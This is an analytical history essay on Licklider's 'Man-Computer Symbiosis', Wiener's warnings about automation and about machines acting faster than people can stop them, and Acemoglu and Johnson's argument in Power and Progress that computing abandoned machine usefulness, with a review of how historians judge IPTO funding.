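# Licklider's man-computer symbiosis as a "road not taken" in Acemoglu and Johnson's Power and Progress

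## What Wiener and Licklider wrote about people and computers

In 1960, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider coined the term "man-computer symbiosis" for a close partnership in which people set goals and judge results while computers do the routine work of thinking. In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson treat it as an early form of what they call machine usefulness, or how well a machine serves human objectives. They trace this idea to Licklider, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Douglas Engelbart. They argue that it is "a road not taken" because computing could have followed it but turned towards machines that imitate and replace people.

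### Wiener on lost livelihoods

Wiener (1894–1964) taught mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and gave the name cybernetics to the study of communication and control in machines and living beings. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system measures the result of its action and uses the measurement to correct its next one. Wiener worked on anti-aircraft fire during the Second World War and refused military work afterwards. From the late 1940s he wrote for the public about what combining feedback with computers would do in factories.

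In 1949 a large corporation asked Norbert Wiener whether it should go into automatic control mechanisms. He turned the company down, and that August he wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers. In the letter, *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (Wiener, 1949), he described the small, cheap, fast computer he would have recommended. It would take readings from thermometers and photoelectric cells, move shafts according to its results, and check that motion with more sensors. Skilled people would have to program it, but the hardware would suit mass production and would lead to "the factory without employees". Wiener guessed that a critical situation would arise within ten to twenty years, or within two if a war drew workers into the armed services.

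Wiener offered Reuther two policies. The union could take part in making the machines and secure the profits for an organisation devoted to labour, or it could try to suppress the ideas completely. He promised to back either one without pay. If the union did nothing, he would look for an employer with a decent labour policy, though he knew of none both honest enough and strong enough to trust. These proposals concern who owns the machines, or whether anyone builds them. Wiener does not discuss in the letter a machine that would make the assembly-line worker more capable. According to the online essay *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, his approaches to the unions never produced the joint planning he wanted.

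In 1949 the New York Times commissioned an article from Wiener on the coming machine age. His typescript, *The Machine Age* (1949), lay unpublished in MIT's archives for more than sixty years. Markoff (2013), in *In 1949, He Imagined an Age of Robots*, reported that the editors asked Wiener to resend his first draft so that they could merge it with the second, but he was travelling in Mexico and gave the project up. An independent scholar, Anders Fernstedt, came across the second draft in December 2012. In the excerpts that the Times then printed, Wiener predicted that the new machines would replace human judgment at all but fairly high levels and could make the routine factory worker not worth hiring at any price. He expected "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty" if factories went on valuing people as they did in 1949.

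Wiener (1950) argued in *The Human Use of Human Beings* that an automatic machine is "the precise economic equivalent of slave labor", and that anyone who competes with slave labour has to accept its conditions. He predicted that the resulting unemployment would make the depression of the 1930s look like a joke. He had already compared automatic machines to slave labour in *Cybernetics* (1948), in a passage that Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* reprints.

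Wiener expected this soon. The big scientific computers cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but much of that paid for new design, and a standard model for factory control would probably cost a few thousand. The same machine could handle most of a factory's accounts, so clerks could lose their jobs along with manual workers. Corner groceries and garages would not be automated, because their business was too small or too varied to justify the expense of programming. He thought industrialists would install the machines wherever they brought a quick profit, regardless of the damage later. In the revised edition of 1954, he no longer felt "as thoroughly pessimistic", because he had met managers who took their social obligations seriously.

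Wiener's timing was badly off. *AI panics*, a 2016 Language Log post, says he underestimated the difficulty of pattern recognition and of controlling complex robots. Computers did spread quickly. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, counts seven general-purpose digital machines in American manufacturing in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later. Some of the predicted job losses also occurred. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* reports that more than a million factory workers lost their jobs in the first wave, including 160,000 members of Reuther's union, but adds that over long periods automation seems to have raised unemployment far less. The slave-labour argument covers a person and a machine that compete for the same task. It leaves out new tasks, the kinds of work that a technology makes possible, so it can accurately describe a displaced machinist's situation but still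 mislead about the economy as a whole.

### Wiener on lost control

Wiener also warned, at the end of the 1949 newspaper article, that machines will do what people ask of them, which may differ from what people ought to ask. He illustrated this, there and for the rest of his life, with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. A machine that learns brings a further risk, because the more independent it becomes, the more it may act against people's wishes. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener wrote that a machine that cannot learn will carry out its instructions literally, while one that can learn may make decisions that its owners would never have accepted.

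Wiener developed the argument in a December 1959 lecture to the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The journal *Science* printed it the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). In it, he attacked the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put in. His main example was a checkers program at IBM. A simple checkers program scores each possible move by adding up weighted factors, such as pieces gained and freedom to move. The learning version also stops from time to time to review past games, and adjusts the weights to match the games that ended in a win. After ten to twenty hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener thought the program had escaped its maker's fully effective control, even though its maker had supplied every factor it considered.

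Wiener saw a danger in machines that act faster than people can understand them. He granted that people can probably understand any machine they build eventually, but a fast machine may finish its task long before they do. He compared this to a driver who reacts only after the car has hit a wall. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold stock before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also imagined a learning machine that decides when to push the button in a nuclear war. Nobody could train it on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning those games differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win under the rules and sacrifice the nation. He concluded that before people start any machine too fast to interrupt, they should be certain that its purpose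 is "the purpose which we really desire".

In this article, Wiener again compared machines to slaves, but he described a different danger. In 1950 he had warned that mechanical slaves would harm free workers by undercutting their wages. His 1960 warning was about the threat to the slave's master. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, and Wiener held that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. A policy on employment or ownership might address undercut wages, but it would do nothing about a machine that pursues the wrong purpose too fast for anyone to stop.

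Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that a machine has no will and, apart from the occasional malfunction, puts out only what people put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. This is a good answer to the claim that machines could defy people, but it does not address the bottle factory, whose machinery has no will and follows its instructions exactly. The owner loses his money because the instructions expressed his wishes badly and he found out too late.

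Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) contrasted a calm paper that Wiener wrote in 1952 with the "almost paranoid obsession" of his later years, and judged the fears largely unjustified. Wiener's mood certainly varied, but his fears came before the calm paper as well as after it. The genie and the monkey's paw both appear in his 1949 article.

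Wiener's last book, *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), contains his fullest account of how people and computers should work together. In it he mocked the "gadget worshiper", who admires machines because they never talk back and hopes to hand them the responsibility for dangerous decisions. He made a similar point in a U.S. News & World Report interview, "Machines Smarter Than Men?", where he called the danger essentially one of "intellectual laziness". His rule was to "render unto man the things which are man's" and to give the computer what belongs to the computer. Computers were faster and more uniform, but the brain could work with vague ideas that no computer of the day could use.

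Wiener proposed that a translation machine offer several versions of a sentence, and that an expert linguist choose among them and correct the machine as a teacher corrects a pupil. The linguist could then translate considerably more text. He thought medical machines should likewise pick out evidence for a doctor and leave the diagnosis open. He wanted people to keep control by seeing intermediate results, so that they could turn back before it was too late. He expected the arrangement in translation to change, however, because the machine might eventually learn enough to manage without the linguist, apart from an occasional refresher course. Although the preface calls unemployment from automation "no longer conjectural", Wiener recommended this mix of person and machine for its reliability and did not claim that it would save translators' jobs.

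### Licklider's "Man-Computer Symbiosis"

Licklider, who later funded research on interactive computing for the US Defense Department, published *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) two months before Wiener's article appeared in *Science*. He took the title from biology. The fig tree depends on one species of insect for pollination, and the insect's larva feeds inside the fig, so neither can do without the other. Licklider hoped people and computers would form a similarly close partnership, and said that none yet existed.

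The partnership's first aim was to bring the computer into the stage at which people are still working out what their problem is. Computers in 1960 solved problems that someone had already formulated completely, and the process stopped if a case arose that the programmer had not foreseen. Licklider thought many problems would be easier to solve by guided trial and error, with the computer exposing flaws in the reasoning. The second aim was to use computers in thinking that has to keep pace with events. He asked readers to imagine directing a battle by the methods then in use. They would spend a day formulating the problem and a day with a programmer, then wait a week for 47 seconds of calculation and get twenty feet of printed numbers suggesting a tactic that needed further study.

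To show that the help was worth having, Licklider described how he had tried to keep track of what he did during the hours he regarded as work in the spring and summer of 1957. He spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. In one case he wanted to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech against noise. No two of the experimenters had defined the speech-to-noise ratio the same way, so he spent several hours making the figures comparable, and then needed only a few seconds to see the answer. He also noticed that he chose problems largely by whether the clerical work was feasible. Licklider admitted that this was slight evidence, since he was the only subject and gave up the detailed record-keeping because it was becoming his main activity. The figure is best read as an illustration of where he thought a computer could help.

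Licklider based his division of labour on that diagnosis. People would set the goals, frame the hypotheses, ask the questions, define the criteria and judge the results. They would also deal with very unlikely events and fill in where the computer had no suitable routine. The computer would turn hypotheses into models and test them against data, run simulations, plot graphs and retrieve information. It could also make elementary evaluations where the statistics allowed, and do some pattern-matching in a secondary role. The scheme includes the safeguard Wiener asked for, a person who inspects results as they come in, but Licklider valued it because it would improve the thinking. He also put a time limit on the human role, writing that people would supply the goals and the motivation "at least in the early years".

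Licklider then listed five things that the partnership needed and that engineers had yet to provide:

- **Time-sharing.** A large computer was too fast and too expensive to wait on one person's thoughts, so many users would have to divide its time among them. Within ten or fifteen years he envisaged "thinking centers" with the functions of a library, linked to one another and to individual users by communication lines.
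- **Memory hardware.** Storing a worthwhile part of the technical literature would take billions of bits and, at current prices, billions of dollars. Licklider proposed to store only figures and references, and to leave the rest in books.
- **Memory organisation.** Users would need to find information by name or by pattern, without a search through everything in order. He described Edward Fredkin's "trie" memory, which stores a word one character at a time, each character leading to the location of the next, so that words with the same beginning share the same space.
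- **Language.** People give one another goals, but they had to give computers every step. Licklider wanted either programs that could find their own way to a stated goal or ready-made routines that a user could call up by name and string together.
- **Input and output.** Most computers offered nothing better than an electric typewriter. He asked for a surface on which person and machine could both draw and write, wall displays for teams, and recognition of about 2,000 spoken words, which some laboratories were willing to attempt in five years.

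Two of these needs, concerning speed and language, overlap with Wiener's worries. Wiener feared that a difference in speed would leave people unable to intervene, while Licklider treated it mainly as a problem of cost. On language, Licklider paraphrased Wiener, joking that travellers to Los Angeles steer by continually reducing the amount by which they are "not yet in the smog". The joke applies the idea of feedback to goals, but Licklider does not address Wiener's question of what happens when somebody states the goal badly.

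Two passages near the beginning of "Man-Computer Symbiosis" bear most directly on the claim of a road not taken. In the first, Licklider wrote that older tools had extended the operator's arm or eye, and the operator had kept the initiative. In some areas, he observed, machines had recently begun to replace people instead, and the men who remained were there "more to help than to be helped". In large computer-centred control systems, they mainly did the jobs that engineers had failed to automate. Licklider called such systems semi-automatic, not symbiotic. He drew nearly the same distinction as Acemoglu and Johnson, between a machine that serves the person and a person who fills in for the machine. However, he applied it to the operator inside the system and did not ask what had happened to the people the system replaced.

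The other passage fits poorly with the idea of two roads. Licklider thought it entirely possible that machines would in time outdo the brain in most functions then considered exclusively human. He cited a program that proved theorems in plane geometry about as fast as Brooklyn high school students and made similar errors. He therefore thought it worthwhile "to avoid argument with (other) enthusiasts for artificial intelligence", a group in which he included himself, by conceding that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future.

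Before that point he expected "a fairly long interim" in which people and computers together would make the main intellectual advances. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much thinking of military significance by themselves until 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". On this account symbiosis comes before machine intelligence and does not compete with it. A defender of the two-roads reading can reply that he made the concession partly to avoid a quarrel, and that an interim of 500 years would in practice be permanent. But Licklider did not argue that people should prolong the interim, or that they should prefer partnership once machines could think better alone.

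Licklider had in mind scientists, engineers and military commanders. A commander might have no more than ten minutes for a critical decision and could not stop to learn typing, so speech recognition mattered. Licklider thought a corporation president would want a symbiotic computer only as a hobby, because business moves slowly enough for briefings and conferences, and specialists could operate the office machines. He did not include factory workers or clerks among the users, and he did not discuss wages or employment. The only employee in the paper is an assistant, whom Licklider spent hours teaching to plot graphs during his weeks of self-observation in 1957. Plotting graphs is among the tasks he proposed to give to the computer. This would augment the scientist and automate part of the assistant's job, but Licklider mentioned only the gain to the scientist.

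## Acemoglu and Johnson's case for machine usefulness

Wages, which Licklider left out of his account of symbiosis, are central to the argument of the economists Acemoglu and Johnson (2023), who revived the idea in *Power and Progress*. They dispute what they call the "productivity bandwagon", the belief that wages rise whenever machines let businesses produce more per worker. In the first step of this supposed process, more productive businesses expand and need more workers. In the second, they bid up pay as they compete for those workers. The second step can fail where employers coerce their workers, face no rivals for their labour or have more bargaining power. Chapter 9, "Artificial Struggle", is mostly about how the first step fails, and about a tradition in computing that might have prevented it.

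### Why better machines may not raise wages

Productivity usually means average output per worker. An employer deciding whether to hire cares instead about marginal productivity, the amount of output one more worker would add. Acemoglu and Johnson illustrate the difference with an old joke about the factory of the future, which employs a man and a dog. The man feeds the dog, and the dog keeps the man away from the equipment. Output per worker is enormous, but the owner would lose almost nothing by dismissing the man, and so has no reason to hire a second man or pay the first one more.

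Robots that weld and paint raise a car factory's output per worker because the plant needs fewer welders, but an extra welder then adds less to output. A popular new car model makes an extra welder more valuable, since the company needs more welders to build it. Software that helps mechanics work more precisely also makes each mechanic worth more to an employer.

New tasks matter even more to the argument than better tools. Henry Ford automated a good deal from the 1910s, but his assembly lines also created new design, technical, machine-operating and clerical work. Employment in the American car industry grew from a few thousand in 1899 to more than 400,000 by the 1920s.

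Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, built a model around this idea. They treat production as a set of tasks, each of which a business gives either to labour or to capital. Automation moves tasks from labour to capital, which always lowers labour's share of the value produced. New tasks in which people have the advantage raise both that share and the demand for labour. Automation also makes production cheaper, and a business that sells more may hire more people for the tasks it has not automated. Leaving aside shifts between industries, the result is roughly:

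change in demand for labour = productivity effect − displacement effect + reinstatement effect

The displacement effect is the loss of work to automation, and the reinstatement effect is the gain from new tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred from industry-level data that American employment grew more slowly over three decades because displacement sped up while reinstatement and productivity growth weakened. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) summarises the same research as showing that displacement and reinstatement roughly balanced from 1947 to 1987 and labour's share held steady, but that displacement then outpaced reinstatement.

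The formula explains why a mediocre machine can be worse for workers than a very good one. Supermarket self-checkout is the standard example of so-so automation. It has a displacement effect, since the shop employs fewer cashiers, but its productivity effect is close to zero because customers now do the scanning. Groceries do not become much cheaper, so people do not buy more of them, and no new jobs appear elsewhere.

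Acemoglu and Johnson expected AI to produce a lot of so-so automation, because people are already good at most of what they do. They argue that a customer-service agent understands a problem partly by sympathising with the customer. If customers reach the agent only after a long series of automated menus, they are already frustrated and the agent learns less from the conversation. Acemoglu and Johnson also cite research on diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina. An algorithm improved diagnosis, but accuracy rose significantly more when the algorithm picked out the difficult cases and passed them to ophthalmologists.

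Acemoglu and Johnson's prediction of small productivity gains depends on how capable the machines are. Their main examples were the language model GPT-3, from 2020, and the game-playing program AlphaZero. Later systems can do much that they thought GPT-3 could not, so the prediction is less convincing now than when they wrote. Their distinction between average and marginal productivity still holds, because even excellent machines can raise output per worker without making an additional worker useful.

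### Human parity and the "road not taken"

History partly explains the emphasis on automation. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed an imitation game. An evaluator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which, and the machine counts as intelligent if it escapes detection. Acemoglu and Johnson derive a scale of machine intelligence from this test. A machine reaches human parity at a task if it does the task at least as well as people do, and the more tasks it reaches parity in, the more intelligent it is. They grant that Turing's own thoughts were subtler, but argue that the field followed the simpler idea.

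The term "artificial intelligence" comes from a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, which Acemoglu and Johnson treat as the first step in the current approach. Herbert Simon, an early researcher in the field, predicted that machines would do any human work within twenty years. Funding dried up when such predictions failed, returned in the 1980s and dried up again. Since the early 2000s, researchers have relied on statistical prediction from large amounts of data instead of reproducing human reasoning, but according to Acemoglu and Johnson they kept human parity as the goal.

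Under the heading "A Road Not Taken", Acemoglu and Johnson set Wiener, Licklider and Engelbart against this history. They take three objections to autonomous machines from Wiener: machines imitate living things imperfectly, they compete with workers as slave labour would, and they may act too fast for anyone to switch them off. The first objection comes from a remark that the best model of a cat is another cat, which they admit Wiener made "in a slightly different context". To support the idea that machines should complement people, they quote his 1949 newspaper draft, in which he wrote that humble people could "live a good life with the aid of the machines". This is weak support for a programme of design. Wiener's later scheme for machine-assisted translation would have been better evidence, but they do not use it here.

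Acemoglu and Johnson quote Licklider's comparison of people and computers and call his analysis "still relevant today". He wrote that computers are fast and accurate but can perform only a few elementary operations at a time, while people are flexible and can reprogram themselves as new information arrives. Just before this comparison, he warned that computers' capabilities were increasing almost daily, which made general statements about them hazardous. He added afterwards that a rigorous version would need many qualifiers. Acemoglu and Johnson leave out these cautions, along with his larger concession that machines alone might eventually dominate thinking. Without them, the passage looks like a lasting reason to prefer partnership, although Licklider expected the balance of abilities to change.

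Engelbart wanted non-programmers to be able to use computers on complex and urgent problems. On 9 December 1968, he presented a prototype mouse at a computing conference, in a demonstration that admirers later called the "Mother of All Demos". His other innovations included hypertext, which links one piece of text to another, and early forms of the graphical interface. Researchers at Xerox developed his ideas further, and Apple used many of them in the Macintosh.

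Apple sold Engelbart's ideas to millions of people, and Acemoglu and Johnson write that the three men's vision "laid the foundations" of some of the most fruitful developments in digital technology. The "road not taken" therefore refers to their claim that the AI industry later pushed this vision to the margins. In MIT News' *An AI challenge only humans can solve* (2023), Johnson spoke of a "fork in the road" that is still open, and called AI an opportunity to "reassert" machine usefulness as a philosophy of design.

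The timing of the wrong turn is less clear. Acemoglu and Johnson place it in the 1950s in their history of ideas, but in their economic history they date the turn towards automation to around 1980, when companies began to use office software, and later robots, to cut labour costs. They also report that the wages of Americans with and without degrees grew at about the same rate until the mid-1970s, two decades after the Dartmouth conference. Siddarth and colleagues suggest a connection between the two turns, writing that the automation of recent decades drew heavily on a robotics tradition that grew out of AI work in the 1980s. If so, the pursuit of human parity was one influence on the turn towards automation, along with the weaker unions and cost-cutting managers that Acemoglu and Johnson also blame.

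Acemoglu had already made much of the argument in *How AI Fails Us*, written with Siddarth and five others. They criticise what they call "actually existing AI", which they identify with OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook's AI laboratory. They object that these organisations try to build systems that outperform people, treat a system's independence from people as a mark of intelligence, and concentrate decisions in a small group of engineers. They also argue on economic grounds that human parity is the least productive range to aim for. Improving a machine that performs far below or far above human level causes little substitution, so the improvement is mostly a gain. Near human level, businesses replace many workers with machines, and the harm to those workers offsets much of the benefit.

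Acemoglu and Johnson prefer projects such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. Computers were already better than people at this task, and medical researchers can use the results. AlphaFold is a good example of a machine that complements people, but it came from DeepMind, which pursues general intelligence, so a laboratory with that goal can still build useful tools.

In their notes, Acemoglu and Johnson write that they know of no earlier work arguing for machine usefulness over machine intelligence, but that their ideas draw heavily on Wiener's 1954 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings* and on "Man-Computer Symbiosis". They recommend a 2015 book by John Markoff for more on Engelbart and on the contrast between two visions of computing. Markoff is the journalist who had reported on the recovery of Wiener's lost article.

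### Four forms of machine usefulness

Acemoglu and Johnson define a machine as useful if it serves human objectives, which it can do without being intelligent. Almost no expert would call a pocket calculator intelligent, and satellite navigation runs on a straightforward search algorithm from 1968, but both are very useful. MIT Sloan's *What is machine usefulness?* gives a narrower definition, that AI "should primarily enhance human capabilities rather than replace them". Acemoglu and Johnson's *New York Times* article, which MIT News quotes, also emphasises augmentation.

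The two definitions differ because a machine can serve people's objectives by doing a job in their place, as a washing machine does. In *It's time to rechart the course of technology*, Acemoglu and Johnson accept that automation is "not harmful in and of itself". They object to an unbalanced set of innovations, with too much automation and surveillance and too few new tasks.

The book describes four ways in which digital technology can be useful in this sense. The most familiar is to make people better at work they already do, as a better chisel does for a carpenter and as the mouse and graphical interface did for computer users. This is the closest of the four to what Licklider wanted for scientists.

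Technology can also create new tasks, though the main example is largely a proposal. During a lesson, software could identify which pupils are having trouble with the same problem and which are ready for more advanced material, and teachers could then adjust the lesson for each group. Acemoglu and Johnson cite research indicating that personalised teaching benefits pupils considerably, especially those from poorer backgrounds. They point out that the software would need the same statistical techniques that businesses use to automate tasks.

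Acemoglu and Johnson use the World Wide Web as their example of better information. By the late 1980s the internet had existed for about two decades, but people had no easy way to find what was on it. Tim Berners-Lee and Robert Cailliau extended Engelbart's hypertext so that a page on one site could link to relevant material on another.

The last form is the creation of new platforms and markets. Fishermen in Kerala, in southern India, sometimes brought a good catch to a beach with too few buyers and left much of it to rot, while buyers a few kilometres away went short. Mobile phone service began to arrive in 1997, and fishermen and wholesalers used it to find out where demand was. Waste and price differences between beaches dropped sharply, and a study found that both fishermen and consumers benefited. M-Pesa, a Kenyan service for sending money by mobile phone, started in 2007 and reached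 65 per cent of the population within two years.

Acemoglu and Johnson suggest that platforms may turn out to be the most important application of the vision they trace to Wiener, Licklider and Engelbart. The example of fishermen in Kerala is good evidence that a digital technology can help people with little money or schooling, but it has little to do with symbiosis. The fishermen used their phones to talk to one another, and no computer helped them frame a problem or test an idea. If the tradition includes this example, it includes almost any digital technology that helps people, and its founders' specific ideas about design no longer matter much.

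### Why the industry neglects it

Many of these examples were great commercial successes, but Acemoglu and Johnson call such technology marginal to the current direction of AI. As evidence, they cite a McKinsey Global Institute estimate that a handful of big technology companies in the United States and China accounted for $20–30 billion of the $26–39 billion spent on AI worldwide in 2016. They add their own judgement that most of this money appears, "as far as we can tell", to go towards data collection for automation and surveillance.

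Their first explanation is that buyers often have financial reasons to prefer automation. Personalised teaching would require more teachers, and tools that gave nurses more responsibility would require more nurses. A school or hospital that is short of money will find automated grading, or anything else that cuts its wage bill, more attractive. In their notes, they add that businesses may want too much automation when it lets them avoid paying high wages. Suppose, with invented figures, that a worker earns $30 an hour but could earn only $20 elsewhere. A machine that does the job for $25 an hour saves the business $5, but the economy as a whole loses because it uses $25 of resources to free labour worth $20. In IFOW's *Reframing AI* (2023), Acemoglu also blames tax systems that tax labour several times as heavily as equipment and software.

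Acemoglu and Johnson also point to exploitative uses. The Web became a medium for advertising and misinformation, and managers can use the same information systems to make better decisions or to watch their staff. Such uses better explain why a useful technology may not stay useful than why nobody builds one. Their remaining reason is that leading researchers gain more respect for matching human performance than for helping people work. Acemoglu and Johnson make the same complaint about generative AI in *History Already Tells Us the Future of AI*, where they say its developers "overwhelmingly favor automation" over augmentation.

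### The assistant who plotted graphs

Licklider's record of his own working hours in 1957 can be used to test whether symbiosis suits workers in general. Acemoglu and Johnson do not sort his tasks by their book's categories, but a reader of both texts can.

| Work in 1957 | Who did it | Who would do it in the partnership | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding information | Licklider | The computer, at his request | Better information for the scientist |
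| Making six experiments comparable | Licklider | The computer | A better tool for the scientist |
| Plotting graphs | Licklider and an assistant | The computer | A better tool for the scientist, and automation of the assistant's task |
| Teaching the assistant to plot | Licklider | Nobody | The task disappears |
| Framing questions and judging results | Licklider | Licklider | More time for the scientist's main work |

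A program that takes over these tasks augments Licklider, who keeps his job and has more time for the part he values. The same program displaces his assistant if plotting was most of the assistant's work, but Licklider does not mention what else the assistant did.

Automating the plotting would not be so-so automation, because plotting took hours and the relations were obvious once the graphs existed, so the gain in productivity could be large. It might also create new tasks, since Licklider could have attempted larger studies that needed people to run experiments or write programs if a computer did the clerical work. But the assistant might not have had the skills for those jobs.

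Siddarth and colleagues describe something similar in the history of arithmetic. In the eighteenth century, astronomers and mathematicians did calculations by hand. Employers later divided this work into simple steps for low-paid human computers with little education, and calculating machines then replaced these workers.

Symbiosis is therefore a good model for workers who set goals and judge results, but a poor one for those who do the routine work that Licklider gave to the computer. To help these workers, Acemoglu and Johnson need new tasks for people and enough bargaining power for workers to share in the gains. Licklider's paper provides neither, and an employer could follow its division of labour exactly and still dismiss an assistant who did the routine work.

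## Historians on whether symbiosis was abandoned

Licklider had no plan for assistants like his own, but he soon had money to build much of the partnership he had described. In 1962 he became the first director of the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), which funded computing research for the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). Historians disagree about what that funding led to. Most of their work predates *Power and Progress*, so it provides evidence about the "road not taken" but does not respond to the book's argument. Few historians of computing have discussed the book directly. Thomas (2023) reviews it in *Machine questions* and names Wiener, Licklider and Engelbart among its sources, but does not test what it says about them.

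### Two laboratories near Stanford

The journalist John Markoff, whose *Machines of Loving Grace* (2015) Acemoglu and Johnson recommend, gives the account closest to theirs. His *Two computer scientists, two visions* (2024) describes two laboratories on either side of Stanford University in the early 1960s. At one, John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", hoped to build a thinking machine within a decade. At the other, Engelbart wanted to extend the capabilities of the human mind, an aim Markoff calls intelligence augmentation.

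Markoff writes that Engelbart's vision, augmentation, took shape first, in the personal computer industry of the 1970s. He thinks McCarthy's came within reach only about sixty years after the two men started, and he does not conclude that augmentation lost. The Pentagon paid for both men's laboratories. Markoff also points out that augmentation "foretells a world in which fewer humans are necessary", since people with better tools can do more work. This weakens the expectation that the choice between the two visions will settle what happens to jobs.

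Acemoglu and Johnson place Engelbart and Licklider in the same tradition, but Licklider initially slowed Engelbart's work. *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO* (Kita 2003) quotes Engelbart's recollection of this. Engelbart had proposed an interactive workstation with its own local computer. Licklider funded him by early 1963, but asked him to connect a display to a large computer in Santa Monica, hundreds of miles away, and to experiment under a time-sharing system still in preparation. Engelbart recalled that the first year was very unproductive for his purposes.

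Around 1960, time-sharing could not support intensive use of displays. Wesley Clark, who designed the TX-2 computer at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, argued against it in an MIT study group that year and lost. Clark wanted one person to work directly with a machine that had a screen. Ivan Sutherland used the TX-2 to develop Sketchpad, a program for drawing with a light pen. Licklider greatly admired Sketchpad but still favored time-sharing whenever he had to choose, and Kita considers his reputation as the progenitor of graphical computing inappropriate for the early 1960s. The supporters of interactive computing therefore disagreed among themselves about whether machines should be shared or personal, and the personal computer owes more to Clark's side.

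Engelbart's laboratory closed in the 1970s. Several of his researchers left for Xerox, ARPA withdrew its support, and the Stanford Research Institute sold his system to Tymshare, a time-sharing company. His equipment was more successful than his larger aim of helping groups of people solve difficult problems together. Markoff quotes him as saying, "If we don't get collectively smarter, we're doomed." The "road not taken" fairly describes that aim but not the mouse, which became standard on personal computers.

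### One budget for symbiosis and AI

At IPTO, Licklider funded interactive computing and AI at the same time. Kita reports that eight of the first nine organisations Licklider funded, in 1963, did work related to time-sharing. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Haigh, 2023) states that ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, with most of the money going to MIT and Stanford. The agency chose well-connected groups without formal competition and did not require specific results from them.

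At MIT, both kinds of research belonged to Project MAC, which began in 1963 as a time-sharing project and took in Marvin Minsky's AI group. Grudin (2009), in *AI and HCI*, puts its funding at $14 million for 1963 and over $20 million a year in the late 1960s, in 2009 dollars. The AI group received roughly a third of the ARPA money, which would be a little under $5 million in the first year. Licklider directed Project MAC from 1967 to 1970.

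McCarthy and Licklider had already worked together at the consulting firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), where they and Edward Fredkin developed an experimental time-sharing system on a PDP-1, a new and comparatively cheap computer. The system served two users at first and later five. When McCarthy lectured on time-sharing for MIT's centenary in 1961, he cited "Man-Computer Symbiosis" as a recent paper on the idea. Licklider was leading a BBN study of future libraries, and his plan treated AI as part of the partnership between people and computers. It was one of the study's five research areas, alongside information retrieval, memory organisation, language processing and communication between people and machines.

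Acemoglu and Johnson write that "nothing of great value" came from the Dartmouth conference of 1956. Haigh largely agrees when the results are judged against what early AI researchers promised. He says the researchers' methods conspicuously failed to deliver the general substitute for human work that Herbert Simon predicted, while optimistic forecasts about graphics, databases and communication by computer eventually came true. But McCarthy, who wrote the call for the conference, also helped to create time-sharing, which belongs to the tradition that Acemoglu and Johnson praise. Haigh adds that McCarthy, Minsky, Simon and Allen Newell played central roles in building what are still the top three American computer science programmes. The conference may deserve little credit for any of this, since McCarthy could have worked on time-sharing without it, but its organisers overlapped with the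 people who built interactive computing.

The two groups at MIT were never close, however. They differed in mission and culture, and in 1970 the AI group left Project MAC to become a separate laboratory. MIT's provost, Wiesner (1971), announced to the university that the new laboratory shared two floors with Project MAC and was seeking broader support for a project in elementary education. Seymour Papert, who ran the laboratory with Minsky, increasingly turned from AI to children's learning. MIT merged the successors of the two groups in 2003, according to MIT CSAIL's *CSAIL 20/60 Timeline*. In the 1960s, ARPA did not make researchers choose between intelligent machines and useful ones, though many of them had a preference.

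### What became of Licklider's programme

Licklider preferred time-sharing because he wanted a network. His 1960 paper had described linked "thinking centers", and in 1963 he sent the researchers he funded an eight-page memo addressed to "Members and Affiliates of the Intergalactic Computer Network". Three of its pages describe an imaginary psychologist using programs and data on distant machines from a console with a screen, a light pen and a typewriter. Licklider admitted that most of the computers might operate together only rarely, but he wanted researchers to develop the capability anyway. Kita argues that this early vision helped lead to the ARPANET, from which the internet grew.

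Much of the rest of what Licklider envisaged followed. BBN began to sell time-sharing through a subsidiary in 1963, three years after Licklider had predicted that such centres would appear in ten or fifteen years. *Transforming computer technology*, Norberg, O'Neill and Freedman's history of IPTO from 1962 to 1986, devotes a chapter each to time-sharing and interactive graphics. Graphical interfaces finally succeeded commercially in 1985, with the Macintosh. Fong, in a chapter of *The DARPA Model for Transformative Technologies*, argues that the government played a role in developing the personal computer similar to its better-known role in the internet. Even Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues write that pluralist and decentralised visions contributed to personal computing, the internet, object-oriented programming and virtual reality.

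One could object that these technologies gave people access to computers but not a partner in thought. Search engines and word processors do little to help people formulate problems, which was Licklider's first aim, but spreadsheets give some help. An accountant can change an assumption, see the results at once and discover that the original question was wrong. This is close to the guided trial and error that Licklider wanted, and millions of office workers have worked this way.

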